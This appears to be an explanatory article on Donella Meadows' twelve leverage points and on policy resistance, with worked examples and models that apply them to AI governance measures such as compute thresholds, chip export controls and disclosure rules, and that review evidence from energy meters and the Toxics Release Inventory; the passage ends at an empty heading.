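# Meadows' leverage points and policy resistance applied to AI governance

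## Meadows' twelve places to intervene in a system

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change can produce a large change in the whole system's behaviour. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), a scientist and writer, ranked twelve such places. Numbers such as tax rates are at the weak end of her list, and the beliefs underlying a system are near the strong end. She worked in system dynamics, a field that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to explain the behaviour of companies, cities and economies by the feedback inside them. People in the field warn that systems often respond to a policy in ways that delay, weaken or defeat it, which they call policy resistance.

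AI governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence through laws, technical standards, export controls, company commitments and agreements between states. Meadows' ranking is a way to compare such measures before their results are known. Policy resistance is a reason to doubt that they will have the results their designers expect. Both ideas rely on a few terms that a bank account is enough to explain.

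### A bank account as a system

*Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009) defines a system as a set of things whose interconnections produce their own pattern of behaviour over time. The foundation of a system is the stock, an accumulated quantity. A flow is the rate at which something fills or drains the stock. In a bank account, the balance is the stock, and deposits, interest and withdrawals are the flows. The owner can build up the balance by spending less as well as by earning more. Installed AI chips are also a stock, which deliveries fill and retirements drain. A country that keeps its old chips running longer can hold the stock up for a while after deliveries fall.

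A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock changes the flows into or out of it. For example, a larger bank balance earns more interest, which makes the balance larger still. This is a reinforcing loop, in which growth causes more growth. In Meadows' example, $100 left alone for twelve years grows to $126.82 at 2 per cent interest, $160.10 at 4 per cent, $251.82 at 8 per cent and $313.84 at 10 per cent. The interest rate is the gain of the loop, meaning how strongly the loop responds to a given change. Doubling the gain from 4 to 8 per cent multiplies the interest earned by about two and a half. Meadows estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage rate, which gives ten years at 7 per cent.

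The second kind of loop, a balancing loop, pushes a stock back towards a goal. Suppose the owner wants to keep $1,000 in the account, which earns no interest, but the balance has dropped to $600. Each month the owner works enough extra hours to make up half of the gap, so the loop has a gain of one half. The balance rises to $800, then $900, then $950, more slowly as the gap closes. If a new monthly bill of $50 arrives that the owner has not allowed for, the balance settles at $900, because the owner earns the extra $50 only when the gap is $100. Meadows finds the same shortfall in a simulated house, where a thermostat set to 18°C holds the room slightly below 18°C because heat leaks out while the furnace works.

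Delay can also make the balance overshoot its goal. If there is no extra bill and the owner acts each month on last month's balance instead of today's, the account climbs from $600 to $800 and $1,000, overshoots to $1,100, stays there for a month, and then slides to $975 before it settles. The goal and the gain are unchanged, and the owner has done nothing foolish. Every loop has some delay, because information about a stock can only affect what happens next.

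### From a flip chart to twelve ranks

Meadows wrote the first version of her list at a meeting about the new global trade regime, which included the North American Free Trade Agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the World Trade Organization. She describes the meeting in *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), an article for the magazine Whole Earth that Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted. She thought the participants were inventing a huge system without any idea how it would behave, and that the controls they proposed, small adjustments of numbers and weak corrective feedback loops, were "PUNY". In response, she listed nine places to intervene on a flip chart.

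In 1999, the Sustainability Institute published Meadows' expanded paper, which listed twelve places. A revised version became "Leverage Points", the sixth chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, published in 2008, seven years after her death. The 1997 article listed nine places but already discussed the three that were added. It included rising above all paradigms as an extra "item 0", and it treated delays and buffers as exceptions within the entries on numbers and physical stocks. The longer list gives each of these its own rank. The book also renames the article's "negative" and "positive" loops "balancing" and "reinforcing" loops.

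The table runs from weakest to strongest. Its AI examples are illustrations and none of them comes from Meadows.

| Rank | Place | Meaning | Illustration from AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | The settings of flows, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | A higher fine for breaking an AI law |
| 11 | Buffers | The size of a stabilising stock relative to its flows | A reserve of AI chips that a company holds against a supply cut |
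| 10 | Stock-and-flow structure | The physical layout of a system | The location of the factories that make advanced chips |
| 9 | Delays | Time lags relative to how fast the system changes | The months between a model's release and an outside safety assessment |
| 8 | Balancing loops | The strength of corrections relative to what they correct | A regulator's capacity to test models and block unsafe ones |
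| 7 | Reinforcing loops | The gain of loops that drive growth | A limit on how fast developers may scale up training |
| 6 | Information flows | Who has access to which information | A duty to report serious AI incidents publicly |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints | Legal liability for harm that a developer's model causes |
| 4 | Self-organisation | The power to add or change structure | A law that lets an agency create new duties as new capabilities appear |
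| 3 | Goals | The purpose that the whole system serves | A developer that gives up the aim of being first |
| 2 | Paradigms | The shared beliefs from which goals and rules arise | The belief that AI development is a race one country must win |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | The ability to hold every worldview lightly | A planning team that works with several rival pictures of what AI is |

### Numbers and physical structure

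Meadows ranks numbers last, although she guesses that as much as 99 per cent of our attention goes to them. She argues that changing a number only adjusts how far a tap is open. The pipes, the information guiding the person turning the tap, that person's goal and the pattern of behaviour all stay the same. Her example is the American national debt, which has deepened for years under both parties, at different rates, while Congress and the president have spent most of their time arguing over taxes and spending. She considers replacing officials similarly weak if the new people work inside the old system.

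Meadows judges an intervention by whether it changes how the system behaves, for example by stopping runaway growth or steadying wild swings. A policy can fail that test and still do people real good. After decades of what she calls the strictest air pollution standards in the world, Los Angeles had air that was less dirty but still not clean. Meadows takes this as evidence that standards are weak interventions, though a resident with asthma might conclude that they work. She partly grants this, writing that numbers such as standards can matter a lot in the short term and to whoever is "standing directly in the flow".

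She also allows an exception. A number becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. Interest rates and birth rates, for example, control the gain of reinforcing loops. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, could work the same way. If a law requires outside testing above the threshold, small changes to the threshold have no effect while every existing model stays below it. Once the threshold drops below the leading models, testing begins and creates a balancing loop. Meadows thinks such critical numbers are much rarer than people believe, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay well away from them.

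The exception makes the ranking harder to test. If changing a number has a large effect, a defender of the list can always say the change must have set off something higher on the list. A fair test has to assign the intervention's rank before the result is known.

Buffers, physical structure and delays rank low for a different reason: people can seldom change them. A lake floods less often than a river because its stock is large relative to its flows. A larger buffer can likewise steady other systems, though it also makes them slow to react. But a dam's storage capacity is hard to change once the dam is built. Hungary's planners once laid out the roads so that traffic crossing the country had to pass through central Budapest, a problem that speed limits and traffic lights could not easily fix. A power plant takes several years to build and then runs for about thirty, so electricity industries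 swing between too much capacity and too little. Meadows says that she would rank delays high if they were easier to alter. In a system with a threshold beyond which damage is irreversible, a delay that is too long leads to overshoot and collapse.

### Why slowing growth outranks better brakes

At rank 8, the list moves from the physical part of a system to its controls. A balancing loop needs a goal, a way to detect departures from the goal, and a response. Meadows measures the loop's strength relative to the pressure on it. Traditional controls on fishing were sufficient until sonar and drift nets let a few boats catch the last fish, even though the controls themselves had not weakened. An AI regulator could likewise become inadequate if models advance beyond what its existing staff and tests can handle.

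In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows adds that every balancing loop has a breakdown point. Her simulated furnace keeps a well-insulated room warm through a freezing night, but in a leaky house the same furnace runs at full power and the room still cools, because the loop that carries heat outside is now stronger than the heating loop. She also notes that society tends to dismantle emergency loops, such as a reactor's backup cooling, because they cost money and are rarely used. Removing them has no visible effect until they are needed.

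Reinforcing loops rank one place higher, at 7. Meadows argues that reducing their gain is usually more powerful than strengthening the balancing loops that restrain them. Her reason is that markets, technology and regulation can all correct the effects of growth, but each has limits and delays, and growth continues while they catch up. Slower growth leaves them less to correct. She compares this to driving too fast, when it is better to slow down than to call for more responsive brakes.

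Meadows prefers slowing a problem's growth to speeding up the correction because she considers growth rates easier to change than response times. She points to things that nobody can hurry, such as the construction of factories or the growth of a forest. Her preference depends on this practical claim, since mathematically either change can have the same effect. A problem that grows at 14 per cent a year roughly quadruples in ten years. If the growth rate were halved to 7 per cent, the problem would only double in that time, but correcting it after five years at the original rate would also limit it to about double. The result depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay.

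Her second consideration is how growth ends if nobody slows it. *Thinking in Systems* puts the world's 2007 rates at about 21 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Growth would stop if births fell by 12 per 1,000 or if deaths rose by 12. In this case, weakening the reinforcing loop through fewer births is clearly better than letting a balancing loop take over through more deaths.

Many social loops at this rank give winners the means to win again, which Meadows calls "success to the successful". She regards antipoverty programmes as weak balancing loops against the accumulation of wealth, and prefers inheritance tax, progressive income tax and good public schools, which slow the accumulation itself. AI development can illustrate a similar loop: companies spend revenue on computing power to train better models, which bring in more revenue. A government could respond with a larger testing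 agency (rank 8) or a limit on how much training runs can grow each year (rank 7). By Meadows' reasoning, the limit is the stronger measure when testing takes long compared with the time between new models. The limit would also need someone able to enforce it, which her argument does not address.

### Information, rules and the power to reorganise

An information flow ranks above both kinds of loop because it can create a loop where none existed. Meadows describes houses whose residents used less electricity when the meter was in the front hall, and the Nonprofit Quarterly text adds that American factories cut toxic emissions after they had to publish them. But she says the information has to reach the right place in a compelling form. The price of fish signals scarcity to fishing fleets, but it makes the scarcity worse because rarer fish are more profitable to catch. Telling the users of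 an aquifer that the water level is falling could start a race to pump it. She would prefer that the price of water rise steeply once pumping exceeds the rate at which the aquifer refills.

An AI disclosure law could go wrong in the same way as the aquifer notice. A report that a rival is close to a powerful new capability might make a developer more careful, or it might make it hurry. The aquifer case also shows that the ranks overlap. Meadows' remedy for an information problem is a price, which looks like a number (rank 12). The price works because it changes automatically with the state of the water, which makes it a balancing loop.

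Rules, at rank 5, define what the people in a system may do. Meadows lists social rules from strongest to weakest as constitutions, laws, punishments, incentives and informal agreements. A voluntary safety pledge by an AI company is an informal agreement, so it belongs at the weak end. She pays as much attention to who writes the rules as to what they contain, and takes the crowd of lobbyists around Congress as a sign of where power lies. She complained that corporations had designed the trade regime's rules, that most of its meetings were closed even to the press, and that it pushed nations to compete by weakening their environmental and social safeguards.

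Self-organisation is the capacity of a system to change anything lower on the list, including its own rules. It needs a varied stock of raw material and a way of testing new combinations. In technology, the raw material is accumulated knowledge, and the test is whether markets or governments will pay for the result. Meadows considers self-organisation the strongest form of resilience and observes that encouraging it means giving up control. It can also make things difficult for policy-makers, because the target of a policy may have the same capacity. For example, an industry that loses access to foreign chips can try new suppliers, new designs and new ways to use the chips it has.

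### Goals and paradigms

Goals rank above self-organisation because everything lower on the list changes to fit them. Balancing loops have small goals of their own, such as a thermostat's setting, but rank 3 refers to the goal of the whole system. The Donella Meadows Project gives the example of a fishery, where a fleet that aims to catch as much as it can behaves very differently from one that aims to keep the fish stock healthy for the long term.

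Meadows infers a system's goal from its behaviour rather than from official statements. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but spends little money or effort on it, she concludes that environmental protection is not its purpose. Applying the same standard to an AI developer would mean judging its goal by how it allocates staff and computing power, and by what it does when a safety concern conflicts with a launch date, rather than by its mission statement. Meadows argues that corporations tend to misdescribe their goal even to themselves. They say it is profit, which she considers only a condition for staying in business, when their real goal is to grow and gain more control over customers, suppliers and regulators. She generally thinks that replacing people does little to change a system, but she makes an exception for a new leader at the top, who can sometimes set a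 new goal for everyone, and gives Ronald Reagan as her example.

Paradigms are the shared assumptions that nobody states because everybody holds them, such as Meadows' example, "growth is good". To show their power, she cites Forrester's remark that whatever the tax law says, exemptions, cheating and constant pressure on the rules bring actual payments close to what the society believes is fair. If he is right, a rule that conflicts with a common belief will lose much of its effect even if nobody repeals it. A treaty to slow AI development could weaken in the same way if the governments that signed it still believed they were in a race.

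Meadows draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for her advice on changing a paradigm, which is to keep pointing out the failures of the old view, speak with assurance from the new one, and put people who hold the new view in visible and powerful positions. Working with the open-minded middle is a better use of time than arguing with reactionaries. Building a model of the system can also help, because it makes people look at the system from outside. The highest-ranked leverage point, detachment from paradigms altogether, is closer to Buddhist practice than to policy, and she describes it that way.

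### How firmly she held the order

Meadows calls the list tentative and its order "slithery", and says that every item has exceptions that can move it up or down. She describes it as an invitation to think more broadly, "not a recipe for finding leverage points". *Leverage Points* supports each rank with reasoning and anecdotes from decades of modelling. It contains no measure that a reader could use to check whether information flows have more leverage than reinforcing loops.

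Her most important caveat is that the higher the leverage point, the more the system resists changing it. This is in tension with her ranking. She ranks delays, buffers and physical structure lower because they are hard to change, but keeps paradigms near the top even though she concedes that societies resist changes to them more than to anything else. She anticipated this objection and answered that changing a paradigm involves nothing physical, expensive or even slow, and that in a single person it can happen in a millisecond. That is a good answer for individuals, but AI policy has to move governments and industries, and for them the difficulty remains.

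The list therefore ranks interventions mostly by the effect they would have if they succeeded. Someone with a limited budget also needs to know the chance of success. A campaign with a one-in-fifty chance of ending the belief in an AI race could be worth more or much less than a reporting law that is almost certain to pass, and readers can't tell which from the ranking.

Knowing that a leverage point ranks high also isn't enough to know which way to push it. Forrester liked to say that managers can usually find the leverage point in their company but more often than not push it in the wrong direction. In his model of the world economy, the leverage point was growth, and leaders were trying to speed it up when the model implied that much less was needed. He made a similar claim about subsidised housing in cities. On this view, an AI policy aimed at a high-ranking leverage point could do more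 harm than a badly chosen fine if policymakers push in the wrong direction.

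## How a system can cancel a policy

Forrester's claim about subsidised housing came from a computer model of a city that he developed with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) reports how four programmes for poor inner cities performed in the model: jobs for the unemployed, training for people on the lowest incomes, federal subsidies, and low-cost housing. The simulated programmes ranged from useless to very harmful, whether judged by the city's economic health or by their long-run effect on poor residents.

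The housing result depends on migration. People move to a place while it is more attractive overall than where they live, and their arrival crowds its housing and job market until the advantage is gone. A city that adds cheap homes therefore draws in poor families until the lack of jobs outweighs the appeal of the homes. This is compensating feedback, a response that offsets the effect of a policy. This feedback alone would leave living standards roughly where they began. Forrester's city ends up worse off because the homes take land that employers could have used, and because deeper poverty creates pressure for more cheap housing. He recommended removing some of the ageing housing and giving the land to businesses.

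How far to trust this result depends on Forrester's model, which he built from statements about how cities work and how people decide, not statistically from historical data. Forrester says depressed areas have too much cheap housing for the jobs available, so the result may not apply to a city with a real housing shortage. It also concerns the place more than the people. A family that moves in for a better flat has presumably gained something, even if the city's average doesn't improve. Meadows notes that many cities later tore down their housing projects, but they may have done so for reasons unrelated to Forrester's mechanism, such as poor maintenance.

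A policy can also look successful before the system responds. In one run of Forrester's world model, halving the normal birth rate in 1970 makes the population fall at first. Living conditions then improve, which pushes the population up again. Forrester concludes that a birth control programme that would work if all else stayed equal may largely fail, because "other things will not remain equal".

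### Several actors and one stock

More generally, Meadows says policy resistance arises when several people or organisations pull the same stock towards different goals, and each tries harder as the stock moves further from its own goal. Her example is the supply of drugs on city streets. Addicts want the supply to be high, the police want it low, and dealers want it in between, where prices suit them. If border agents seize more drugs, street prices rise. Addicts then commit more crimes to pay for their habit, while suppliers use the higher profits to buy planes and boats that can evade the patrols. Supply ends up close to where it was, although everyone is working harder.

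Romania is Meadows' most serious case. By her account, the government abruptly banned abortion for women under forty-five in 1967 because it wanted a larger population. The birth rate tripled, then slowly fell almost to its previous level, although abortion and contraception remained illegal. It fell mainly because women had dangerous illegal abortions, which tripled the maternal mortality rate. Parents also abandoned many unwanted children to orphanages. The ban was the first law the new government repealed after the regime fell.

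The policy barely changed the birth rate in the long run, but it had terrible effects that the birth rate does not measure. The additional children born in the first few years also remained part of the population after the birth rate returned to its old level, because births are a flow and the population is a stock. An AI policy could likewise have lasting effects even if the flow it targets returns to its old level.

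Meadows says that overpowering the resistance can work as long as a government has enough power and keeps using it. She prefers letting go of an ineffective policy, since much of the behaviour it was meant to correct may be a response to the policy itself. She cites the end of Prohibition in the United States in 1933, after which most of the disorder around alcohol ended. But if a policy is still achieving part of its aim, abandoning it gives up that part. Her advice therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how much of the policy's effect the resistance has cancelled.

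Meadows thinks the best remedy is a goal that all sides can share. Hungary was also worried about its birth rate and found that cramped homes were one reason for small families, so it gave larger families more living space. This only partly worked, though she considers it far better than the Romanian policy. In the 1930s, Sweden chose the goal that every child should be wanted and well cared for. It offered free contraception and abortion, along with support for families in need. Its birth rate has since risen and fallen several times without causing alarm. Sweden escaped the trap by giving up its target for births, so its example offers little help to a government that insists on its original goal. Meadows grants that a shared goal is not always possible, and two states that want opposite things from the same stock of AI chips may not find one.

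### Why decision-makers miss the feedback

Forrester thought that people usually understand the parts of a system well but are bad at working out how the parts will behave together. The managers he interviewed at troubled companies could explain what they were doing and why. But when he put their stated policies into a model, those policies were often enough to cause the trouble. The managers blamed outside forces and sometimes responded by doing more of what was hurting them.

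John Sterman, another system dynamics researcher at MIT, studied this problem in an experiment reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). People managed stock in the Beer Distribution Game, a simulated supply chain, and tried to keep total costs low. Delays make this difficult. A player who runs short orders more beer, and if she forgets that it is already on its way, she orders it again the next week and later has far too much. The players did systematically worse than the best possible result. Sterman found that a simple rule of thumb, in which people start from an anchor and adjust, explained their orders well. He attributed their poor performance to several "misperceptions of feedback".

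*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) reports an experiment with a similar game in which every player knew the distribution of customer demand. The experiment also removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect, the tendency for swings in orders to grow from the retailer back to the factory. The effect persisted, so better information about demand is not enough to stop people mismanaging a delay. But a government has analysts and far more time to think than players in a laboratory game. The experiments give a reason to check whether officials have allowed for a response, but they can't show that officials have failed to.

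### Four related traps

Meadows uses the word "trap" for a system structure that keeps producing the same trouble whoever is in charge. Policy resistance is one trap, and eroding goals is another. In eroding goals, people lower a standard to match poor performance, which they think is worse than it is because they remember the worst results and dismiss the best. The lower standard leaves a smaller gap to correct, so people put in less effort and performance gets worse. An AI developer could fall into this trap by treating the shortened safety tests for its last model as the normal amount of testing for the next one. Meadows' remedy is to keep standards absolute or, better still, to base them on the best past performance.

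Rule beating means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Vermont introduced a complicated approval process for dividing land into lots of ten acres or less, and now has a remarkable number of lots slightly larger than ten acres. European countries restricted imports of feed grain in the 1960s but overlooked cassava, a starchy root that animals also eat, so cassava from Asia replaced corn from North America. AI developers could beat a compute threshold in the same way, by training models just below it. Meadows thinks enforcing a rule more strictly usually makes the distortion worse. She recommends treating evasion as information about the rule's faults and redesigning the rule so that people's ingenuity serves its purpose.

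In escalation, each competitor aims to be slightly ahead of the other, so every advance by one leads to an advance by the other. This reinforcing loop can be useful when the competitors seek something like a cure for AIDS. During the arms race, Meadows says, the United States and the Soviet Union exaggerated each other's weapons to justify building more of their own. One way out is for one side to stop competing, which can work if it is determined enough and can survive its rival's short-term advantage. The other is to negotiate limits, which add balancing loops to the system.

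Meadows illustrates success to the successful, one of the reinforcing loops at rank 7, with a contest in her neighbourhood that offered $100 for the best display of Christmas lights. The winning family spent the money on more lights and won three years in a row, after which the organisers suspended the contest. She suggests helping weaker competitors, giving prizes that don't help in the next round, or limiting any winner's share, as antitrust law does. But she warns that very large companies can gain enough power to weaken antitrust enforcement. Losers can also leave the competition and start something new, unless the winner can crush or buy it.

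These traps can reinforce one another. A developer that leaves an AI race has to survive its rival's short-term advantage, which may become permanent if revenue pays for better models. Leaving unilaterally, Meadows' way out of escalation, therefore hurts a developer most in a market where being ahead already helps the leader stay ahead.

### How much of the effect survives

A simple model with invented figures shows how much a response can change a policy's effect. Suppose a policy cuts a country's chip supply by D = 100 units a year. The offset share is the fraction of this direct effect that compensating feedback has cancelled, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

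In the first case, the response is proportional to the gap that remains, G. Smuggling might work like this if people smuggle chips only while a shortage makes it profitable. With gain g, the response supplies g units for every unit still missing, so G = D − gG and therefore G = D/(1 + g). The offset share is g/(1 + g), so a gain of 1 cancels half of the policy, a gain of 3 three-quarters, and a gain of 9 nine-tenths. No finite gain cancels all of it, because the response would stop if the gap disappeared. For the same reason, the bank account with an unexpected monthly bill settled below its owner's goal.

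Factories are different because they continue to produce after the shortage that prompted their construction has eased. Let R be replacement capacity, and suppose it grows each year in proportion to the gap, so that dR/dt = k(D − R). The gap is then D × exp(−kt), which shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the response cancels the policy completely. If D = 100 and k = 0.25 a year, 78 units are missing after one year, 61 after two and 37 after four.

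The country still loses many chips in the meantime. Its total shortfall over all years is D/k, or 400 units, the same as if the full cut had lasted four years and then ended. A policy can therefore gain time for the country imposing it even if the response eventually cancels its effect. Faster replacement reduces that time, with a total shortfall of 1,000 units if k is 0.1 but only 200 if k is 0.5. Whether the time gained justifies the policy's drawbacks depends on what the imposing country does with it.

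The effect on installed chips also lasts longer than the effect on annual supply. If one-fifth of the installed stock retires each year, the shortfall in installed chips peaks about four and a half years after the cut, at 164 units below the level without the policy. By then, replacement has already closed two-thirds of the gap in annual supply. Someone who watched only production would think the policy's effect was almost over when the country's shortage of computing power was greatest.

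### What backfire requires

A policy backfires when the system's response exceeds the policy's direct effect and leaves its aim further off than it would have been without the policy. Neither version of the model can produce this outcome, because the response in both comes from the gap, so it fades as the gap closes and never goes past zero. Anyone arguing that a policy will backfire has to identify something else that keeps driving the response after the gap closes.

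Learning and scale could create a reinforcing loop. As domestic factories produce more, they become cheaper and better, which attracts further investment even without a shortage. Adding a growth term mR gives dR/dt = k(D − R) + mR. With k = 0.25 and m = 0.05, replacement capacity rises towards 125 units a year. After about eight years, it passes the 100 units that the policy removed, and from then on the country has more chips each year than it would have had without the policy. If m were as large as k, capacity in this model would grow without limit.

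Even then, when the policy backfires depends on how we measure it. By year eight, the country has missed out on about 300 units, and the later surplus does not make up for them until around year 25. A policy-maker who cares about the next decade and one who cares about the next half-century could reasonably disagree about whether the policy was a mistake.

Delay can cause a temporary backfire without any learning. Suppose that a factory takes four years to build, and investors order capacity each year equal to a quarter of the gap they can see, ignoring what is already under construction. Nothing opens for four years, so they keep ordering and end up ordering too much. Capacity reaches 100 units in year eight and 150 in year twelve. If closures take as long as construction, capacity then falls below 100 before settling. This is the same mistake that players make in the beer game, and careful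 planning could avoid it.

The housing example contains both kinds of response. Migration closes the gap between the city and other places, which only cancels the benefit. Forrester gets a worse result because he also includes employers' loss of land and growing demand for cheap housing. A critic who accepted the migration effect but rejected the other two would expect the housing programme to be ineffective rather than harmful.

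### Telling the outcomes apart

The table gives the annual supply gap in each version of the model. For weakening, it uses a proportional response with a gain of 0.65. Negative numbers mean supply is higher than it would have been without the policy.

| Years after the cut | Weakening | Delayed cancellation | Backfire from learning | Backfire from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
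| 2 | 61 | 61 | 59 | 100 |
| 4 | 61 | 37 | 31 | 100 |
| 8 | 61 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 61 | 5 | −14 | −50 |
| 16 | 61 | 2 | −20 | −17 |

Weakening, delayed cancellation and backfire from learning are almost impossible to tell apart after two years. Backfire from delay looks like the most successful policy until factories begin to open. Early results are therefore a poor basis for judging whether a policy has worked, and the path of the gap over several years is much more informative. The gap shrinks quickly and then levels off under weakening, while under delayed cancellation it keeps shrinking by a similar proportion each year.

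Changing the policy can also help distinguish a proportional response from accumulating capacity. If the government cuts supply by a further 20 units, a proportional response with a gain of 0.65 leaves the gap permanently about 12 units wider. With accumulating capacity, the gap widens by the full 20 units and then closes again. If the government lifts the policy, smugglers lose their business and supply returns to its old level. If the response included new factories, they remain, and supply could exceed its old level provided that they can compete with imports.

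Backfire from learning should show up as falling unit costs and investment that continues after shortages have ended. A glut caused by delay should instead bring idle factories, falling prices and cancelled projects. Price also matters in the other cases, because replacement chips that cost twice as much may close the gap in units but still leave the country worse off.

All of these tests require an estimate of what supply would have been without the policy. If domestic production rises by 50 units but would have risen by 30 anyway, only 20 of those units are a response to the policy. Counting all 50 would give an offset share of one-half when the true figure is one-fifth. Economists who study Chinese firms' responses to US export controls address this problem by comparing firms the controls affected with similar firms they did not.

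### Explaining any failure after the fact

Critics could object that policy resistance can explain any disappointing policy in hindsight. Meadows is open to this objection when she lists farm surpluses, drugs, health care costs and unemployment as problems that have survived years of effort. The survival of a problem is weak evidence that the system resisted. The effort may have been too small, or officials may have failed to enforce the policy. The policy may even have worked while something else made the problem worse. Job programmes that never ended unemployment could still have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

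Forrester's claim that policies which help in the short run usually do harm in the long run has a similar weakness, because a failed policy confirms it and he can say that a successful one has not yet had time to do harm.

The examples are also a biased sample. Meadows found illustrations of all her traps in a single week of the International Herald Tribune, but newspapers report trouble more often than rules that work. She also gives examples of rules that work, including traffic lights, parking meters and broadcasting permits. She argues that most people comply with such rules most of the time when they have agreed to them and understand their purpose, although penalties are still necessary for the few who don't comply. Resistance should therefore be strongest where the target of a policy rejects its goal and has the means to respond. A chip embargo against a large industrial country meets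 both conditions far more clearly than a common format for reporting AI incidents.

The Romanian case is better evidence than the list of persistent problems because it includes a sudden change, a partial reversal while the law stayed the same, and a rise in maternal deaths that shows how people responded. But it is only one country, and other influences on births could have contributed to the fall.

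To make the idea testable, someone has to state, before the policy begins, who will respond, by what means, how strongly and how soon. Homer and Hirsch (2006), in *System Dynamics Modeling for Public Health*, recommend computer simulations for a related purpose, searching systematically for health policies that can overcome resistance. A forecast for a chip restriction might be that domestic factories will fill a quarter of the remaining gap in supply each year. If they filled only a tenth, or if smugglers supplied most of the missing chips, the forecast would be wrong, even if the restriction still disappointed its designers.

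## Evidence for the ranking from outside AI

If Meadows' order is right, changing who has information should usually do more than changing a tax, and changing a system's goal should do more than either. Anyone who uses her list to compare AI policies relies on that order. The evidence for it comes from other fields, mainly energy use, pollution, public health and conservation. Meadows offers two cases for information flows, both with numbers.

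### Electricity meters in the hall

Pearce's *The Simplest Way to Improve Performance* (2016) reproduces a detailed version of Meadows' story about electricity meters. A suburb near Amsterdam had almost identical houses, but for unknown reasons some had the meter in the basement and others in the front hall, where the family walked past its turning wheel many times a day. During the oil embargo of the early 1970s, people discovered that the houses with hall meters used one-third less electricity. Every household paid the same price, and the families were similar.

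This is close to a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside event sorts people into comparable groups. If the builders placed the meters without regard to who would live there, the meter's location is the obvious explanation for the difference. But Meadows doesn't say how many houses there were. The difference was also noticed during a crisis, when Dutch households were paying unusually close attention to energy, and a visible meter might have had much less effect in an ordinary year.

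Later Dutch results are far less impressive. *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use* (Edwards, 2010) describes a study that followed households with energy monitors for 15 months and found that their savings did not last. Waag's *Smart meter saves less energy then expected* reports a government study in which smart meters saved less than 1 per cent. Planners had expected about 3.5 per cent, which was itself only about a tenth of the difference in Meadows' story. Most of those meters sat in a cupboard, and a display cost extra, so Meadows could reply that the information never reached the right place. The monitors are harder for her to explain because their purpose was to make consumption visible.

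### The Toxics Release Inventory

Her second, much larger case is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories have had to report their yearly releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Meadows says that emissions fell by 40 per cent within two years of the first publication, although the law set no limits or fines for them. Some companies announced plans to cut theirs by 90 per cent. She relied on what factories reported and presumed that their actual emissions had fallen too.

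Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked this by comparing the reports with readings from air monitors run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. Marchi and Hamilton also tested the reports using Benford's law, which says that in many sets of measurements the first digit is 1 about 30 per cent of the time and 9 less than 5 per cent. The monitor readings suggested that honest reports should show a similar pattern, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. The paper concluded that plants were probably not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

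Reported releases can fall without any dishonesty. NACWA, an association of American wastewater agencies, found that factories had wrongly listed acids they used to neutralise wastewater as releases, when the correct figure was often zero. Suppose a plant reports 100 tonnes one year, including 30 tonnes of neutralised acid. If it corrects the mistake the next year, its reported releases drop by 30 per cent while its actual releases stay the same. NISS's *EPA Toxic Release Inventory (Data Quality)* describes other oddities, such as identical amounts moving from one reporting category to another. A rule change can also make releases appear to fall. According to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the EPA decided in 2006 to let more plants file a short form instead of the detailed one. Someone adding up the detailed forms could mistake the missing entries for cleaner production.

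Some of the decline was real. The EPA estimates that the average project to reduce pollution at its source cut a plant's releases by 16 per cent in the first year, after allowing for other influences. Plants reported 480,000 such projects between 1991 and 2023. But these figures don't show whether publication prompted the projects, and the EPA lists changes in output, outsourcing and new pollution laws as other reasons why releases can fall. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui examines this problem for petroleum refineries, where disclosure and other regulation operated at the same time.

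*Are management-based regulations effective?* studies about 31,000 plants, all of which had to disclose their pollution. In the 1990s, 14 states also adopted rules requiring companies to plan how to manage it. Plants under these rules reduced their reported releases by more than plants elsewhere. This fits Meadows' ranking of rules above information, but testing that order would require some plants that had to plan but didn't have to disclose.

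Disclosure probably contributed to the fall in releases, although 40 per cent is a poor estimate of its contribution. Even if the estimate were right, the case would only weakly support Meadows' ranking, because it would show that information can matter a great deal but not that a tax or an emissions limit of similar cost would have achieved less. AI transparency rules raise the same measurement problem when developers report their own figures.

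### From twelve ranks to four

Sustainability researchers have used the list more than anyone else, usually in a shorter form. In 2017, David Abson and colleagues grouped the twelve places into four characteristics of a system. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* matches these characteristics to Meadows' ranks as follows.

| Characteristic | Meadows' ranks | What it covers | Depth |
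|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 to 10 | Measurable quantities and physical elements | Shallow |
| Feedbacks | 9 to 7 | Interactions that dampen or reinforce change | Shallow |
| Design | 6 to 4 | Information flows, rules and the power to reorganise | Deep |
| Intent | 3 to 1 | Goals, values and the worldviews behind them | Deep |

*Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* uses conservation to illustrate the difference between shallow and deep leverage points. Enlarging protected areas is a shallow intervention, though the paper still calls protected land crucial. Giving biodiversity a right to persist changes the system's design, and replacing the exploitation of nature with respect for it changes the system's intent. Researchers who apply the Five Ps framework to AI policy also group neighbouring leverage points in this way.

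Depth describes the kind of change, not its size. Moving an electricity meter from the basement to the hall counts as deep because it alters an information flow, while a carbon tax counts as shallow however high it is. Black, Leventon and Anderson (2023), in *Nudging leverage points*, compare a shallow intervention to pushing a lever close to its pivot, where the effort moves very little. In their example, switching from diesel to electric cars leaves the preference for private cars unchanged, whereas a commitment to public transport for all would shift investment from roads to railways. But they also write that the concentration of greenhouse gases is what ultimately matters. By that standard, a shallow change that cuts emissions this decade could be worth more than a deep one that takes thirty years.

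### Where real policies sit

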